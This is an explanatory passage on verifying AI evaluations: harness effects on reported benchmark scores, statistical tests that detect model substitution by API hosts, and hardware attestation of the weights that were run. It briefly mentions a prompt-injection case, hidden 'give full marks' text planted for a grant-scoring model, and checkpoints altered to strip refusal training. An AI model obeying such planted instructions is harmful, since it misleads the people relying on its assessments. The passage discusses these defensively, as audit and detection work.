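Errors can also enter in the sentence that reports the score. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) audits Praxa, an AI agent system whose web address appears on the paper. The paper describes a report on 139 test cases that lists zero "gating failures", although 27 cases failed. The developers had exempted known faults from the check that decides whether new code can go ahead, so "zero gating failures" was correct, but "zero failures" would have been false.

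The same audit covers a method for shortening an agent's history. The method cut input tokens in the next request by 94.39%, but the reduction was 46.54% when the count included the request that did the shortening.

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show the same problem on a larger scale. On the day OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of both 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so 62.7% doesn't mean that the model won 62.7% of the games.

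The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
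|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort. The gap between the harnesses was 45.1 points at high effort and 35.9 at maximum effort. ARC Prize runs each setting once and doesn't average, so 99.9% is the best of six runs with the Provider Adapter. The other five ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%.

Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort with its own notes and 99.9% at high effort with OpenAI's memory features, so neither score belongs to the weights alone. Re-grading couldn't turn one score into the other, because Astra took different actions in the two runs. The harness also has to extract each action during the game, and according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking agent*, it accepts either free text or a structured format. If it misread an action, the game would continue from the wrong position,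 and re-grading the replies couldn't correct that.

The opening text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% without naming the harness. Many reports then compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The news site TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one, which is still a large improvement.

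A harness change had also raised Sol's score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

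OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its models train and run with them. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparisons between developers, and expects a future general AI to succeed with it. It originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because people can build their own intelligence into them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's objection applies less to OpenAI's features, which don't contain strategies for particular games. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, so readers can compare developers and also see how OpenAI's models perform with the settings they train and run with.

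### The Maverick that people could download

Two different models shared the name Llama 4 Maverick, whereas in the Astra case the same model had two harnesses. When Meta released Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, as quoted by Willison, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena (now Arena), a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. That version ranked second, but Meta released a different checkpoint for download.

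LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and criticised Meta. In the statement reprinted by Willison (2025), it said the ranked model was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The 1417 was a real result for that version, which the public couldn't download. LMArena then tested the released checkpoint, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder. The site also pointed out that the differences between neighbouring models were often marginal, so the fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality.

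Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site, found that Meta had tested as many as 27 private versions in one month. If a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best, chance alone will raise the published score. Cohere also objected that nothing guaranteed that the ranked version matched the public one. Arena replied in *Our response* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for.

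LMArena had promised in April 2025 to update its rules. According to LMArena, its September 2025 policy marked scores from votes before a model's release as preliminary. That policy didn't yet require a statement that the tested and released models were the same. The 30 April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires the developer of a model listed early to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one the developer intends to release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. The rule makes a false claim easier to punish, but it still relies on the developer's word until someone compares the two models.

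### A form for a bounded claim

A bounded claim covers only what the evidence supports. It needs six parts, filled in here for Astra's 99.9% and for the first Alder-8B run, in which the larger model Cedar-L answered ten questions.

| Part | Alder-8B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | The checkpoint, tokenizer and template, each with its hash | GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort; the weights aren't public |
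| Route | Alder-8B answered 90 questions and Cedar-L answered 10 | OpenAI's API |
| Harness | The tester's wrapper, with its version and settings | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter |
| Evaluator | The number after "the answer is", compared exactly with the reference | Number of actions compared with a human baseline |
| Item set | 100 named mathematics problems | ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games |
| Exclusions | Cedar-L's answers don't count, and the ten crashes count as failures | None stated; this was the best of six effort settings, with one run each |

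The claims then read: "On these 100 problems, this Alder-8B checkpoint answered 63 correctly, with ten crashes counted as failures" and "At high effort, with OpenAI's context-management features, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one run on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games." A headline can still give just the name and percentage if the full claim is close by.

Anyone with the saved replies, the reference answers and the grading code can check the evaluator, the item set and the arithmetic, and can spot published claims that go beyond them. Checking the artefact and the route requires other evidence, because regrading gives "The answer is 81" the same mark whether Cedar-L or Alder-8B produced it.

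## Statistical tests of models behind an API

Suppose a hosting company sells access to Alder-8B, and a tester runs a benchmark through the company's API. The tester can't hash the weights, disable the model or read a counter inside the runtime. The API returns only text, usually with a model name the company supplies, so the tester has to judge from the text whether it came from Alder-8B.

A single reply is rarely enough to identify the model behind an API, because many models can write "The answer is 81". But models differ in how often they give each acceptable reply, so a tester can send many requests to both the host and a trusted reference copy, using the same requests for each, and compare the replies. The reference is normally a copy on the tester's own machine if the model's weights are public. For a closed model, it is the developer's own API, so the comparison can check a reseller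 but not the developer.

### Comparing two sets of replies

In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin named this task model equality testing. Their test measures the gap between two sets of replies with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a rule for how similar any two replies are. Their rule compares two texts character by character. A simpler rule gives 1 if the replies are identical and 0 if they aren't. With either rule:

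MMD² = average similarity within the reference's replies + average similarity within the host's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

With the simpler rule, this equals the sum of the squared differences between the reply frequencies. Suppose the tester asks both Alder-8B and the host to name a fruit, 100 times each:

| Reply | Reference | Host | Squared difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
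| Apple | 60% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Banana | 30% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Mango | 10% | 30% | 0.04 |

MMD² is 0.24, so the MMD is about 0.49. Two sets of replies from the same model would also differ a little, so the tester needs to know how large a gap chance can produce. A permutation test finds out:

1. Mix all 200 replies and deal them at random into two new sets of 100.
2. Compute MMD² between the new sets.
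3. Repeat this 1,000 times. In this example, the results are typically about 0.01, and about one in 20 exceeds 0.04.
4. Reject the host's claim if the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The real value of 0.24 is far above 0.04, so the tester rejects the claim. If the host's replies had the same distribution as the reference's, the tester would wrongly reject the claim about 5% of the time.

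### Why partial substitution is hard to detect

A host can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it reroutes a random share r, the frequency of each reply becomes:

host = (1 − r) × Alder-8B + r × substitute

Subtracting Alder-8B's frequency from both sides gives:

host − Alder-8B = r × (substitute − Alder-8B)

If the host reroutes only a fraction r of requests, every difference is multiplied by r, so the MMD is multiplied by r and MMD² by r². In the fruit example, rerouting 10% of requests lowers the share of "apple" only from 60% to 56%, and MMD² is 0.0024 instead of 0.24. With 100 replies from each side, chance alone often produces a larger gap.

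Collecting more replies reduces the effect of chance. With n replies from each side, the typical MMD² between two sets from the same model is proportional to 1/n. To detect substitution in a fraction r of replies equally reliably, n has to grow roughly as 1/r². Detecting 10% substitution therefore takes about 100 times as many replies as detecting full substitution, or about 2,000 from each side if full substitution takes 20.

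### Ranking each reply

The rank-based uniformity test makes better use of each request by checking how typical the host's reply is for that prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use this procedure:

1. Send a prompt once to the host and 100 times to the local reference copy.
2. Have the reference copy score all 101 replies. At each position, it ranks every possible token from most to least likely. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.
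3. Find the percentage of reference replies that score lower than the host's reply, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat with 100 different prompts and test whether the 100 percentages are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

If the host runs the same model in the same way, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the reference replies, so about ten of the percentages should fall in each tenth of the range. A compressed copy that produces unlikely tokens more often would give too many high percentages. The host receives each prompt only once, so the tester can use ordinary user questions instead of repeated prompts that the host might notice.

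Zhu and colleagues mixed genuine replies with replies from quantized copies, in proportions from 0% to 100%, and averaged the detection rate across them. For four-bit copies of three models, the average was 39% to 64% with the rank test and 21% to 63% with MMD. For eight-bit copies, the average was at most 16% with either test, and for some models it was close to the 5% expected from false alarms. A host serving an eight-bit copy would therefore usually pass either test.

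The tests also react to differences unrelated to the weights. One host of a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each reply, and the MMD test rejected it in every trial. After the team restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%. The MMD test rejected even a genuine model in 8% to 14% of trials when it was moved to a different type of GPU, which changes the rounding.

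### What an honest host may change

A missing space is easy to fix, but hosts also choose the temperature, add system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and switch extended reasoning on or off. Any of these can change the replies without changing the model. The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the honest host uses the same set-up as the reference copy.

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on services for coding agents, which read, edit and run code for a user. They served the genuine Qwen3.5-27B model in nine configurations, taken from its documentation and common practice, and ran six existing tests on each. With reasoning switched off, the MMD test and the rank test rejected the genuine model in every audit. Each of the six tests rejected the genuine model too often in at least one configuration.

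A larger audit makes false accusations more likely. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with a single reference set-up, the average false-accusation rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0% with four. More data makes a test better at detecting any real difference, including one caused by an honest host's different system prompt, so a detected difference does not prove that the model has changed.

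Ignoring small differences doesn't solve the problem either, because permitted changes can produce larger differences than dishonest ones. In the same experiments, three permitted configurations of Qwen3.5-27B were 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units from the default, while three altered versions of the model, including a four-bit copy, were 1.7 to 3.1 units away. With a tolerance wide enough to accept every permitted configuration, the test detected none of the altered versions.

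### Looking at tool choices instead of words

One response is to measure behaviour that legitimate changes barely affect. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three calendar programs for scheduling a meeting. Models choose among such tools consistently, and a system prompt that changes the wording of a reply may not change which tool the model picks.

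AgentProv uses 20 such situations and asks about each 50 times. The 1,000 requests typically cost well under a dollar in total. It shuffles the order of the tools and keeps their descriptions similar in length, so that neither order nor length can determine the choice. It then applies the simpler MMD rule, under which two replies match only if they choose the same tool in the same situation.

The team compared 36 checkpoints in all 630 possible pairs, and AgentProv told every pair apart. It also accepted all 36 models when the team compared each one with itself. The MMD test on ordinary text did equally well on both counts, so these results don't show an advantage in detection. The difference appeared when the team added system prompts to five models without changing the weights:

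| Added system prompt | MMD on text: false alarms | Rank test: false alarms | AgentProv: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One sentence telling the model to be helpful | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

AgentProv raised one false alarm in 15 trials, or 7%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 32%. Lu and colleagues rebuilt AgentProv from its description and found that it rejected 20% of honest services even in their default configuration. They suggest that its threshold doesn't allow for variation between sessions with the same model.

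AgentProv's perfect detection rate also applies only to full substitution. Wang and colleagues mixed replies from GPT-4o with replies from the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and did the same with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. When the smaller model supplied half the replies, AgentProv accepted both mixtures.

For both pairs, replacing all the replies raised MMD² above its level for the genuine model. Replacing half of them produced 29% of that rise, close to the 25% predicted by the calculation above. Replacing 30% produced 8% to 9% of it, against a prediction of 9%.

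### Counting the replies that don't fit

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds on a difference between honest changes and partial substitution. A higher temperature makes all of a host's replies slightly less likely under the reference copy of the named model. Rerouting 10% of requests to another model leaves most replies unchanged but produces a few that fit the named model badly.

The method measures surprise by the probability that the reference copy gives each token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. For a whole reply:

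z = (total surprisal − expected total) ÷ √(total variance)

The expected total and the variance come from the reference copy's own probabilities at each position. A z of 3 means that the reply is three standard deviations more surprising than a typical reply from the named model. An audit then has four steps:

1. Collect one reply to each of 200 prompts and compute its z with the reference copy.
2. Find the single temperature at which the 200 values of z add up to nearly zero. This removes most of a shift that affects the whole batch.
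3. Count the replies that still have a z above 3.
4. Reject the host's claim if the count exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, the team generated honest replies with 16 to 19 configurations of each model. The configurations differed in temperature, penalties for repeating words and precision of the weights, and one added a default system prompt. The resulting threshold, between five and eight replies out of 200, is high enough that every configuration would pass at least 95% of the time.

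Counting the replies with a z above 3 can partly avoid the 1/r² rule. If honest replies never had a z above 3, a few substituted replies would be enough to expose the host, and the number of requests needed would grow only as 1/r. In practice some honest replies do, so the count has to exceed a threshold. With a threshold of seven and 10% substitution, at least eight of the 200 replies must have a z above 3, and only about 20 of the 200 come from the other model.

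The team collected 143,955 replies from real APIs for about $30. It simulated dishonest hosts by mixing replies from a substitute model with replies from the named model. The table shows how often API-TAIL detected a host that rerouted 10% of requests to a closely related model. For Qwen, the substitute was the previous release. For Gemma, it was a model from the same family that uses only part of its network for each token. The last column covers 26 hosts that the team considered honest.

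| Named model and request type | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests | Worst false-alarm rate, 200 requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short replies | 19% | 33% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary use | 41% | 69% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short replies | 56% | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ordinary use | 98% | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

An audit with 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and also needed two to eight minutes on one GPU. Unrelated models were easier to detect than related ones. After the team raised the thresholds of the MMD and rank tests to allow for the same honest configurations, the tests could no longer detect 10% substitution in the short-reply trials with 200 requests.

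API-TAIL almost completely missed the previous Qwen release as a substitute when its developer's own platform served it. The detection rate for ordinary requests never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. When another company served the same release, API-TAIL detected it 98% of the time with 200 requests at the same share. Detection rates therefore depend on how a company serves a model as well as on the model itself.

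The false-alarm rates also depend on the list of honest configurations. API-TAIL rejected the Qwen developer's own service in 3.5% of short-reply audits when the list included repetition and similar penalties, and in 26.9% when the team removed them. The team's list of 26 configurations did not include a host adding its own system prompt, and such a host failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with ordinary use.

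Nobody confirmed which weights the 26 hosts were running. The team classed them as honest based on their documentation, advertised precision and a 20-prompt check that they obeyed the temperature setting. If some hosts were secretly rerouting a few requests, their passes, which the table lists as correct, would be missed detections.

### Agreeing on the permitted set-ups

CertClaim makes the list of permitted configurations part of the claim. Instead of asking whether a service matches one reference, the tester asks whether it matches any of six to nine permitted set-ups. The procedure has three steps:

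1. Run the genuine model on coding tasks in every permitted set-up and record how it behaves.
2. Give the service similar tasks and record the same evidence, such as the order in which it inspects, edits and tests code, and the number of calls it makes. Some separate prompts, including a version of the rank test, add evidence that depends more directly on the weights.
3. Compare the service with each set-up, and reject the claim only if the evidence rules out all of them.

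CertClaim requires a single set-up to explain all the evidence. Suppose a host serves a four-bit copy of Alder-8B whose working habits look like the genuine model with reasoning off, but whose token ranks look like it with reasoning on. The host would pass if each kind of evidence were matched to a set-up separately, but CertClaim rejects it because neither set-up explains both. For a four-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B served in a permitted set-up, this requirement raised the detection rate from 66.7% to 100%.

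Lu and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model, task and agent program, using eight named models. They report that CertClaim kept false accusations at an acceptable level in all 18, while the best of the six older tests did so in 12. Their standard is lenient, because a test passes if its true false-accusation rate could plausibly be 5% or less. For one model, a measured rate of 7.1% counted as acceptable.

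Using one batch of tasks, CertClaim detected rerouting in 88% to 100% of audits, depending on the model, when a service rerouted half of its traffic, and in 71% to 100% when it rerouted about a quarter. It detected merged models, whose weights are an average of the named model's and a relative's, less reliably. For one Mistral model, merges in which the original weights made up at least three-quarters of the average changed its behaviour less than the permitted changes did.

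The older tests failed in large part because they used a single reference, not because of the evidence they collect. When Lu and colleagues compared AgentProv's tool choices with every permitted set-up, those choices separated Qwen3.5-27B from all of its substitutes, including the four-bit copy. Even with this change, AgentProv still made too many false accusations on three closed models.

API-TAIL and CertClaim disagree about which compressed weights belong on the list of accepted configurations. API-TAIL sets its thresholds using configurations that include four-bit weights. CertClaim permits official eight-bit copies but treats the developer's official four-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B as a substitute. A host that serves the four-bit copy could therefore be honest by API-TAIL's standard but not by CertClaim's. To judge the host, a buyer has to know what precision it promised.

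CertClaim's guarantee against false accusations also requires an honest service to keep one permitted set-up throughout the audit. It does not cover a host that adds an unlisted system prompt or changes its settings halfway through.

### A cheap test with a strict reference

Relays such as OpenRouter pass requests on to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit of 250 short requests, which repeat five simple questions 50 times each. The questions include which of several letters, numbers or colours the model would pick. Models tend to favour certain options even when the prompt asks for a random choice.

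The tester uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts for each question with 1,000 stored replies from the reference. A formula then combines the five results so that one very unusual result can outweigh four ordinary ones. For four models, an audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of 6 to 96 cents for the stored replies.

The team used 16 models to test all 240 combinations of a named model and a full substitute. Even for the hardest combination, the average p-value was about 0.005. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the API were serving the named model.) For the four models in the cost analysis, the test gave the right verdict in more than 99.5% of audits.

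These results require the host to use the same settings as the reference. The team kept the genuine models in place and changed the settings in 26 ways:

- With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a lower limit on reply length, the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits, but some minor changes made the other three models fail often.
- With moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, the genuine DeepSeek model passed at most 1% of audits.
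- With large changes, the genuine GPT-6 Sol never passed. Some of these were changes that few honest hosts would make, such as an instruction always to choose the first option.

A strict test like this suits a relay whose operator promises to forward requests unchanged, because adding a system prompt would break that promise. It is a poor test of whether a host with its own settings is using the right weights.

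Miao and colleagues also estimate the share of requests that another model answered. For each candidate substitute, they find the mixture with the named model that best fits the counts, then choose the candidate with the best fit. When each model answered half the requests, the estimated share was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 replies per question and three points with 200. These errors were measured in simulations that used stored replies and always included the real substitute among the candidates. If a hidden system prompt had caused the difference in replies, the calculation could still yield a substitute and a share.

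### Audits of real hosts

Wang and colleagues cite two surveys of commercial services. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that 11 of 31 hosts of Llama models produced replies that differed from the study's reference. Yage Zhang and colleagues examined 17 resellers of well-known models and tested 24 model services from three of them, and 11 of the 24 failed an identity check. Some of the differences were large, such as a small GLM model sold as GPT-5.

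Neither figure is a fraud rate for the whole market, because the 24 services came from only three companies and both surveys used tests that have since rejected honest hosts with unusual settings. Such settings could plausibly explain a modest statistical difference, but probably not a small model being sold as GPT-5.

Wang and colleagues ran three tests on nine open models hosted through OpenRouter. The MMD test accepted one of the nine, the rank test accepted two and AgentProv accepted seven. The hosts don't disclose their set-ups, so nobody knows which verdicts were right.

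Five of the nine hosts reported more prompt tokens than the team had sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt or a different chat template. The MMD test rejected all five. AgentProv accepted four of them, but all three tests rejected the fifth, which had about 25 extra tokens. This pattern fits hidden prompts having caused many of the rejections, but it doesn't rule out different weights.

The same team also checked nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter against OpenAI's own API. AgentProv accepted all nine.

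### What a rejection establishes

A rejection is evidence that the host's replies differ from those of the reference, or from those of every set-up on the tester's list. It doesn't establish the cause or whether the difference was intended, because a cheaper model, a system prompt, a search tool or a software fault could each produce the same result. In the Azure case, an ordinary fault lowered a model's score by 13 points. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to check the host's documented settings and its token counts before drawing conclusions.

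Some rejections will also be wrong by chance, and the fraction of rejections that are wrong depends on how common substitution is. Suppose a tester audits 100 hosts, ten of which reroute requests. A test that detects 69% of dishonest hosts and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones would flag about seven dishonest hosts and four or five honest ones, so roughly 40% of the accusations would be false. If unlisted settings raised the false-alarm rate to 37%, the tester would accuse about 33 honest hosts. Repeating the audit with new prompts would reduce chance errors, but an honest host with an unlisted setting would keep failing.

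These tests give one verdict for a whole batch, so a rejection doesn't show which replies came from another model. API-TAIL gives each reply a z value, but in a batch of 200, several replies from Alder-8B may be above 3, and many from another model may be below it. A tester therefore can't delete the replies with high values and assume the rest came from Alder-8B.

Evidence of which model wrote an individual reply usually requires the provider's help. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a hidden statistical mark in the short reasoning summary that some services show beside an answer. A separate system may write that summary, so a correct mark doesn't prove that the claimed model wrote the answer.

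### An audit today and a benchmark last month

A pass can mean that the model is genuine or that the test was too weak. In API-TAIL's trials with short Qwen replies, a host that rerouted 10% of requests to the previous release would have passed two audits out of three. A useful report of a pass therefore includes the smallest share of rerouted requests that the audit could reliably detect, and the substitute models to which that figure applies. A provider that recognises audit requests can also pass by answering them with the genuine model.

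Even a very sensitive audit covers only the requests sent during it. Suppose the tester ran the benchmark through the host in September and audits the host in October. The host may have replaced a four-bit copy in between, or the benchmark may have run during a busy week when the host sent overflow traffic to Cedar-L. In both cases, an October pass would be correct but would provide little evidence about the September score. An October failure wouldn't show that the September answers were wrong, either.

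A tester who saved the benchmark's prompts and replies could in principle run the rank test and API-TAIL on them, because both tests need only the text and a local copy of the public weights. The tester would have to set the thresholds using genuine replies from the claimed model to similar questions. A small benchmark would still provide limited evidence. With ten substituted replies out of 100, as in the first Alder-8B run, API-TAIL's detection rates for closely related models ranged from 1% to 98%.

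Testers can't score old replies from a closed model locally because they don't have its weights. The best option is to mix audit requests into the benchmark run and send the same requests to the developer's API, so that the audit at least covers the same hours as the benchmark score. A host that routes requests by subject could still treat audit requests differently, so they should resemble the benchmark's questions.

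## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

Statistical tests can suggest that a host's replies didn't come from Alder-8B, but they can't tie a published score to particular weights. A cooperative host can provide stronger evidence by running the benchmark on hardware that signs a description of what it loaded, or by publishing a mathematical proof of the calculation along with the score. Both methods compare a run with known hashes, so someone first has to establish the correct hashes.

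### Signed files

In model signing, the developer of Alder-8B hashes the release's files and signs the hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the developer signed those hashes and that the downloaded files still match them. This is safer than posting a hash on a web page, because an intruder who replaced both the file and the hash still couldn't produce the developer's signature.

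Build provenance is a signed statement of how a file was made, such as which source code a company compiled to produce a runtime. Readers can check it by compiling the same code, but only if the code is public and compiles to identical bytes each time. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) uses an alternative called an attestable build, in which protected hardware compiles the program and signs a statement linking the hash of the source code to the hash of the result.

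Signed files show who published a checkpoint or how a program was built, but not what ran. A valid signature on Alder-8B wouldn't have revealed that ten answers came from Cedar-L.

Signatures are still needed, because comparing a checkpoint with a reference is useful only if the reference is the right one. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested a method that compares a checkpoint with a trusted original to detect whether someone has removed its training to refuse harmful requests. The method caught 53 of 57 altered checkpoints. But when the uploader named another altered copy as the "original", it flagged neither of the two altered checkpoints that Hurtado tried. Hurtado concludes that the reference needs a hash signed by the publisher or a history attested by hardware.

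### Hardware that signs what it loaded

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and from the people who run the machine. The processor also encrypts the program's memory. Older versions, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine and can work with some Nvidia GPUs, which makes them practical for language models.

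When the protected program starts, the hardware hashes the loaded code to produce a value called a measurement. The chip signs the measurement with a key meant never to leave the chip, and the chip maker's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one. This process is called remote attestation.

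The launch measurement covers only what the hardware loaded at the start. A server usually loads a model's weights later, so its measurement would be the same with Alder-8B, a four-bit copy of it or an empty model directory. The server therefore has to hash the weights itself and include that hash in a signed statement. People can trust the hash if they can inspect the server's code and check that it matches the launch measurement.

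### One attested evaluation

Suppose the developer of a closed model won't release its weights, and an auditor won't release the 100 test questions. They could use a procedure based mainly on the protocol that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Attestable Audits*:

1. The two sides publish a manifest with the hashes of the server program, weights, tokenizer, chat template, test set and evaluator. The auditor can no longer change the questions unnoticed.
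2. The host starts the server in a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The server creates a new pair of encryption keys.
3. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip signs the measurement, the server's public key and the nonce. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the manifest. The nonce shows that the report isn't a copy from an earlier session.
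4. The developer makes the same checks. Each side then encrypts its files so that only this server can open them.
5. The server decrypts the files, hashes them in protected memory and stops if a hash differs from the manifest. If it hashed the files on disk instead, the host could swap them before the server loaded them.
6. The server runs the questions through the model, and the evaluator grades the replies.
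7. The server signs a statement containing the file hashes, the nonce, a hash of the raw outputs and the score. Anyone can check it against the manifest.

Schnabl and colleagues omit protection against replayed reports from their published 2025 protocol, though they say a real system needs it. The nonce added here for that purpose follows Duddu and He (2026), *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. This design also signs the raw outputs so that the replies can be regraded later, which isn't possible with the 2025 protocol because it signs only the total score.

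### From small classifiers to language models

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that used Intel SGX to attest facts about a model's training data, training, accuracy and individual answers. Each statement includes hashes of the files involved, so a reader can link statements that involve the same file. For example, one statement might give the accuracy of a model with a certain hash, and another might show that the same model produced a particular answer.

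Attesting a whole accuracy test added at most 0.35% to the running time. Attesting a single answer added 40% to 3,955%, because the hardware took 29 milliseconds to attest and the smallest model took less than a millisecond to answer. To reduce this overhead, the team had the hardware certify a software key once, then used that key to sign each answer. The paper's table lists the new overheads as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table work out to 17% to 117%.

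The largest of these models had fewer than 15 million parameters. Schnabl and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, and the server generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes.

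Inference cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with the GPU, and the enclave roughly doubles the processor's cost. The team expected a version with a protected GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

Duddu and He have since used Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100 GPU to answer questions about private documents. Hashing the weights of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 58 to 65 seconds, once per launch. After that, hardware attestation added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time.

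| Design | Tested on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues, 2024 | Small classifiers, Intel SGX | At most 0.35% extra time for an accuracy test |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Four-bit Llama-3.1-8B, Nitro Enclaves | About 48 times the GPU price per token |
| Duddu and He, 2026 | Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, TDX and H100 | About a minute of hashing, then 0.07% to 0.13% extra time |
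| Imamura, 2026 | Security checks on a Python script, Intel SGX | None reported |

The percentages and the price ratio measure different things. Both sets of percentages compare an attested job with the same job already running in a TEE, so they exclude the overhead of the TEE itself. Duddu and He cite earlier benchmarks in which this overhead was less than 7%.

Limited memory can also force evaluators to test a compressed copy of the model. Schnabl and colleagues had to use a four-bit copy in their enclave. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the 16-bit model scored 58.9% on the GPU. They attribute the gap to the difference in precision and context size. In their design, a TEE can compress the full model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. This shows that the compressed copy came from the full model, but not that both would get the same score.

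The 51.4% score also depends on the grader, because leaving out unreadable replies would raise it to 57.4%. A signed hash of the grading code identifies the rule that produced the score. But if the auditor shows that code only to a regulator, the public can't learn the rule from the hash.

### Designs for closed models and grant applications

Imamura's paper addresses the case where a company won't disclose its weights. A matching hash shows that the same file is present, but not how the model behaves. In Imamura's proposal, an open-source auditing program runs a benchmark inside a trusted execution environment and signs the score together with the hash of the weights. Later, an open-source server hashes the weights it has loaded and includes that hash in its own attestation. If the two hashes match, a customer knows that the model now running is the one that got the score.

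The customer doesn't have to repeat the benchmark, so one audit can support any number of deployments. Imamura has tested only the signing of audit results, using the Python script, so the overhead of the proposal for language models hasn't been measured yet.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a public agency's use of a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring instructions secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but an applicant who appeals needs evidence that the agency used the approved model and instructions. The proposed record links hashes of the original application, the cleaned-up text, the full prompt and the output to the attested server.

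The clean-up happens outside the TEE. It removes hidden instructions, such as "give full marks" in white text, but a faulty version could also delete a paragraph of the application. The signature would then correctly show that the model received the shortened text. An auditor would have to rerun the clean-up on the original file to find the missing paragraph. Bicakci's paper presents a design without measurements.

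### When the attested program contains a fallback

If the tester had run the original Alder-8B wrapper in a TEE, the hardware would have measured the wrapper. The wrapper would have hashed Alder-8B's weights, forwarded ten questions to Cedar-L as before, and signed the total of 72.

All the hashes match the manifest and the signature is valid. The program ran as written, but its code includes a fallback. The signature therefore has to cover the branch taken for each question as well as the program. For the baker problem, the signed entry would need the same fields as a good log entry, including the branch ("forwarded after memory error") and the model that answered (Cedar-L, as named by its API).

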